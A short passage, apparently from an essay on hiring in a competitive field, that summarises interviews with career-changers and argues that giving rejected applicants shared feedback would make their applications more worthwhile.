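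Of the 25 people interviewed for that article, 18 were experienced professionals trying to enter the field. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to do so. Seven no longer felt able to keep investing in the career change, and five had started building something of their own instead. Most of the 18 came forward after reading an earlier article on the same subject, so people with frustrating experiences may be overrepresented. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had found work from those still looking.

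With several candidates for every opening, many people will have to stop trying, whatever employers do. How much they lose depends partly on how soon they learn their chances. Seven interviewees wanted more feedback, and at least one organisation has tried sending shared comments to everyone rejected at the same stage. This takes little staff time and would make a rejection more informative than Pivotal's £10 figure implies. In the example above, an application would break even if what the applicant learned from it were worth £30.
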